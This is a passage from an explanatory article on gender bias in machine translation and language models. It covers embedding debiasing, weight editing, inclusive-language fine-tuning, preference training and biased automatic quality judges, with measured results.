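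Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, showed that this happens in practice. They took the 500 words most associated with women and the 500 most associated with men before the correction, and had a program sort their corrected vectors into two groups without giving it gender labels. The groups matched the old associations for 92.5 per cent of the words, where random sorting would give about 50. A classifier trained on 1,000 corrected vectors identified the former association of 4,000 others with 88.9 per cent accuracy. Results were similar for vectors that other researchers had trained from the start to keep gender in a single number, which users could then discard.

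Gonen and Goldberg conclude that the gender direction measures a word's association with gender but doesn't determine it. A developer who removes the direction and then tests for bias along it will find none, even if other bias remains. They give the example of a résumé classifier that never receives an applicant's gender but learns to prefer words associated with men. The corrected vectors would still contain enough information for it to learn this preference, much as the invented hiring model could still use "executed" after losing the gender field.

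Recovering gender from a model's vectors does not prove that the model uses it, so looking at the output is a better test. Staliūnaitė and colleagues applied this kind of removal to occupation words inside OPUS-MT. WinoMT accuracy hardly changed, going from 67.95 to 68.13 per cent in Spanish and from 48.57 to 48.42 per cent in Russian. Translation quality also stayed the same. Some individual translations did change despite the stable averages. In Ukrainian, for example, the mechanic was translated as a woman every time after the removal, even when the English pronoun was "they".

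### Editing a language model

Newer methods try to separate stereotypes from facts, so that "the king" implies a man but "the doctor" does not. Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil (2025), in *Dual Debiasing*, gave models sentences about 219 occupations with stereotypes but no defined gender, and about 13 pairs with a defined gender, such as king and queen. They found directions in the models' internal responses related to stereotyped and factual gender, then edited the weights to remove the directions linked to stereotypes, except those linked more strongly to facts.

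Gender stereotypes are hard to separate from factual gender in a model. Editing one general-purpose model removed about 99 per cent of the measured association with stereotypes in each edited layer, but also 54 to 69 per cent of the association with factual gender.

They also edited ALMA-R, a language model with 13 billion parameters trained for translation. The table shows its stereotype and gender gaps on WinoMT and its COMET score, which measures general quality, for translation from English.

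| Language and model | Stereotype gap | Gender gap | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| German, original | 30.5 | 3.7 | 86.7 |
| German, edited | 22.6 | 3.3 | 85.1 |
| Czech, original | 26.3 | 2.1 | 89.7 |
| Czech, edited | 18.0 | 14.6 | 88.5 |

The edit reduced the stereotype gap by about a quarter in German and a third in Czech, and lowered quality by just over a point. In Czech, it also made the model much worse at translating women than men. A gentler version that kept more of the factual gender information brought the Czech gender gap down to 7.2, but left more of the stereotype in place. In German, the gentler version made the model better at translating women than men, by 10.1 points. A developer who checked only the stereotype gap would count every version as a success and miss these gaps between women and men.

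Translation into English lost almost no quality, perhaps because English has fewer gendered words for the edit to disturb.

### Fine-tuning for a different kind of answer

Training examples can also teach a model to use neutral or paired forms instead of choosing one gender. *Translate With Care* did this with the neutral "one", which somewhat reduced general quality. *Integrating gender inclusivity into large language models via instruction tuning* (Wróblewska and Żuk, 2025) did it for Polish, where writers traditionally use masculine nouns for mixed groups and often for women. Annotators rewrote laws, news and other texts with feminine forms, paired forms such as "prawnik/prawniczka" (lawyer) or neutral words such as "kadra" (staff). The researchers then fine-tuned several open models on the rewritten texts.

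The best model, Bielik-11B, learned to revise Polish text in this way, and its F₁ score for making the right changes rose from 0.5 to 68.7 out of 100. The starting score is so low partly because the measure penalises every unnecessary change, and the untrained model rewrote a great deal. Detailed guidelines raised the untrained model's score only to about 3. The 68.7 comes from a version trained without those guidelines. Versions trained with them scored about 41 when the guidelines were in Polish and 59 when they were in English. The researchers suggest that the training examples alone teach the behaviour, which makes the guidelines largely redundant.

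The translation results depended on the direction. BLEU rose from 47.6 to 57.3 from inclusive Polish into English. It fell from 41.5 to 34.3 from English into Polish, where the model has to produce the inclusive forms, even though the reference translations were also inclusive. A second score, based on matching letters, fell in this direction too. Accuracy on a Polish test of general knowledge dropped by less than a point.

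Wróblewska and Żuk conclude that a model can learn inclusive language without losing translation quality. They rightly point out that BLEU penalises a valid inclusive form that differs from the reference. When a person rated 114 translations, inclusive forms appeared in both good and bad ones, which shows that inclusive wording and quality can vary separately. But the ratings compared translations with high and low BLEU scores, not the model before and after training, so they do not establish how much the training reduced translation quality in Polish.

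Broader training can help even when it doesn't target gender. Manna and colleagues found that instruction tuning improved a model's use of pronouns.

### Preference training and its judges

Developers often finish a language model by showing it pairs of answers and training it to prefer one. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) uses a common method, direct preference optimisation, to reduce gender bias in language models generally. For one pair, the penalty is

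−log σ(β × [log(π(chosen) / π₀(chosen)) − log(π(rejected) / π₀(rejected))])

π is the probability that the model now gives an answer, and π₀ is the probability before this training. The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the method keeps the model close to its old probabilities. The penalty falls as the chosen answer becomes more probable relative to the rejected one.

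For "The doctor asked the nurse to help her", a developer can easily tell that "la doctora" should be preferred and "el doctor" rejected. When the English leaves the gender open, a developer who prefers each gender in half the pairs for fairness would, by the formula, change nothing. The opposing pulls cancel when the odds between the two forms are the same as before training, so a model that favoured "el doctor" by 9 to 1 would continue to do so. With β at 0.5, the developer would have to prefer the feminine in three quarters of the pairs to reach even odds. In ordinary fine-tuning, by contrast, equal numbers of masculine and feminine examples pull the model towards an even split.

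The choice of judge can also introduce bias. Human judges are expensive, so developers may have a program score the translations, as *Improving LLMs for Machine Translation Using Synthetic Preference Data* (2025) did with CometKiwi, which estimates quality without a human reference translation. *Watching the Watchers* (2024) found that most such programs give feminine forms lower scores, even when the context shows that the person is a woman. They also mostly score gendered forms higher than neutral ones.

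A slight bias in the scoring program is enough to teach the model a uniform preference that no person chose. If the program scores "el doctor" a hundredth of a point above "la doctora" whenever the source text doesn't specify gender, the masculine version ranks higher in every such pair, and the model learns from those rankings.

*FairQE* (2026) describes a more accurate scoring system, which compares versions of a translation with the gender changed before it gives a score. Where the English stated the gender, the system scored about 90 per cent of cases correctly, 18.7 percentage points more than CometKiwi alone. By these figures, CometKiwi was wrong in nearly three cases out of ten, so a developer who used CometKiwi to choose between such translations would often choose the one with the wrong gender.

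### Who chooses the proportions?

Balanced training cannot supply the doctor's gender, which "o bir doktor" does not specify. Even if it lowers the probability of "he" from 80 to 50 per cent, the system still has to write one pronoun. Beam search will choose whichever is slightly more probable, so an irrelevant detail of wording may decide the doctor's gender. Sampling will choose at random and be wrong about half the time.

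Developers also have to decide what proportion of the sentences about each occupation should refer to women. Saunders and Byrne chose 50 per cent by writing one sentence with "his" and one with "her" for every occupation. Another developer could have followed employment statistics, and no amount of training data would show which choice was right. Leaving the data unchanged is a choice as well, since it adopts the proportions that earlier writers happened to produce.

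The choice matters less when the sentence states the gender. In the earlier calculation, a default of 9 to 1 in favour of a male doctor outweighed the word "her", which multiplied the odds of the feminine by 5. After balanced training, the default is 1 to 1, and the same "her" makes the feminine five times as likely as the masculine. The default doesn't have to be exactly even, because a clue of that strength outweighs any default with a masculine share between about 17 and 83 per cent, whichever gender the clue indicates. For a job in which 70 per cent of workers are men, an even split and the employment figures would therefore both give correct translations. For a job that is 95 per cent male, the employment figures would set the default at 19 to 1, and the model would still use the masculine for a woman whom the text calls "her". This is a practical reason to prefer a target more even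 than the workforce.

These corrections are valuable because they stop a translation from contradicting its source. But they affect relatively few words, since guesses far outnumbered errors in the TED talks that Rescigno and colleagues examined.

A better-balanced model could still help with guesses about gender if the software around it used the model's uncertainty. Staliūnaitė and colleagues argue that a system should ask for clarification or offer several translations when a source is ambiguous. If a model gave "he" and "she" equal probability only when the text left gender open, the software could use those probabilities to detect when to do this. This wouldn't work with a model that has a strong masculine default, because it can give "he" a 90 per cent probability whether the text mentions a man or doesn't specify gender.
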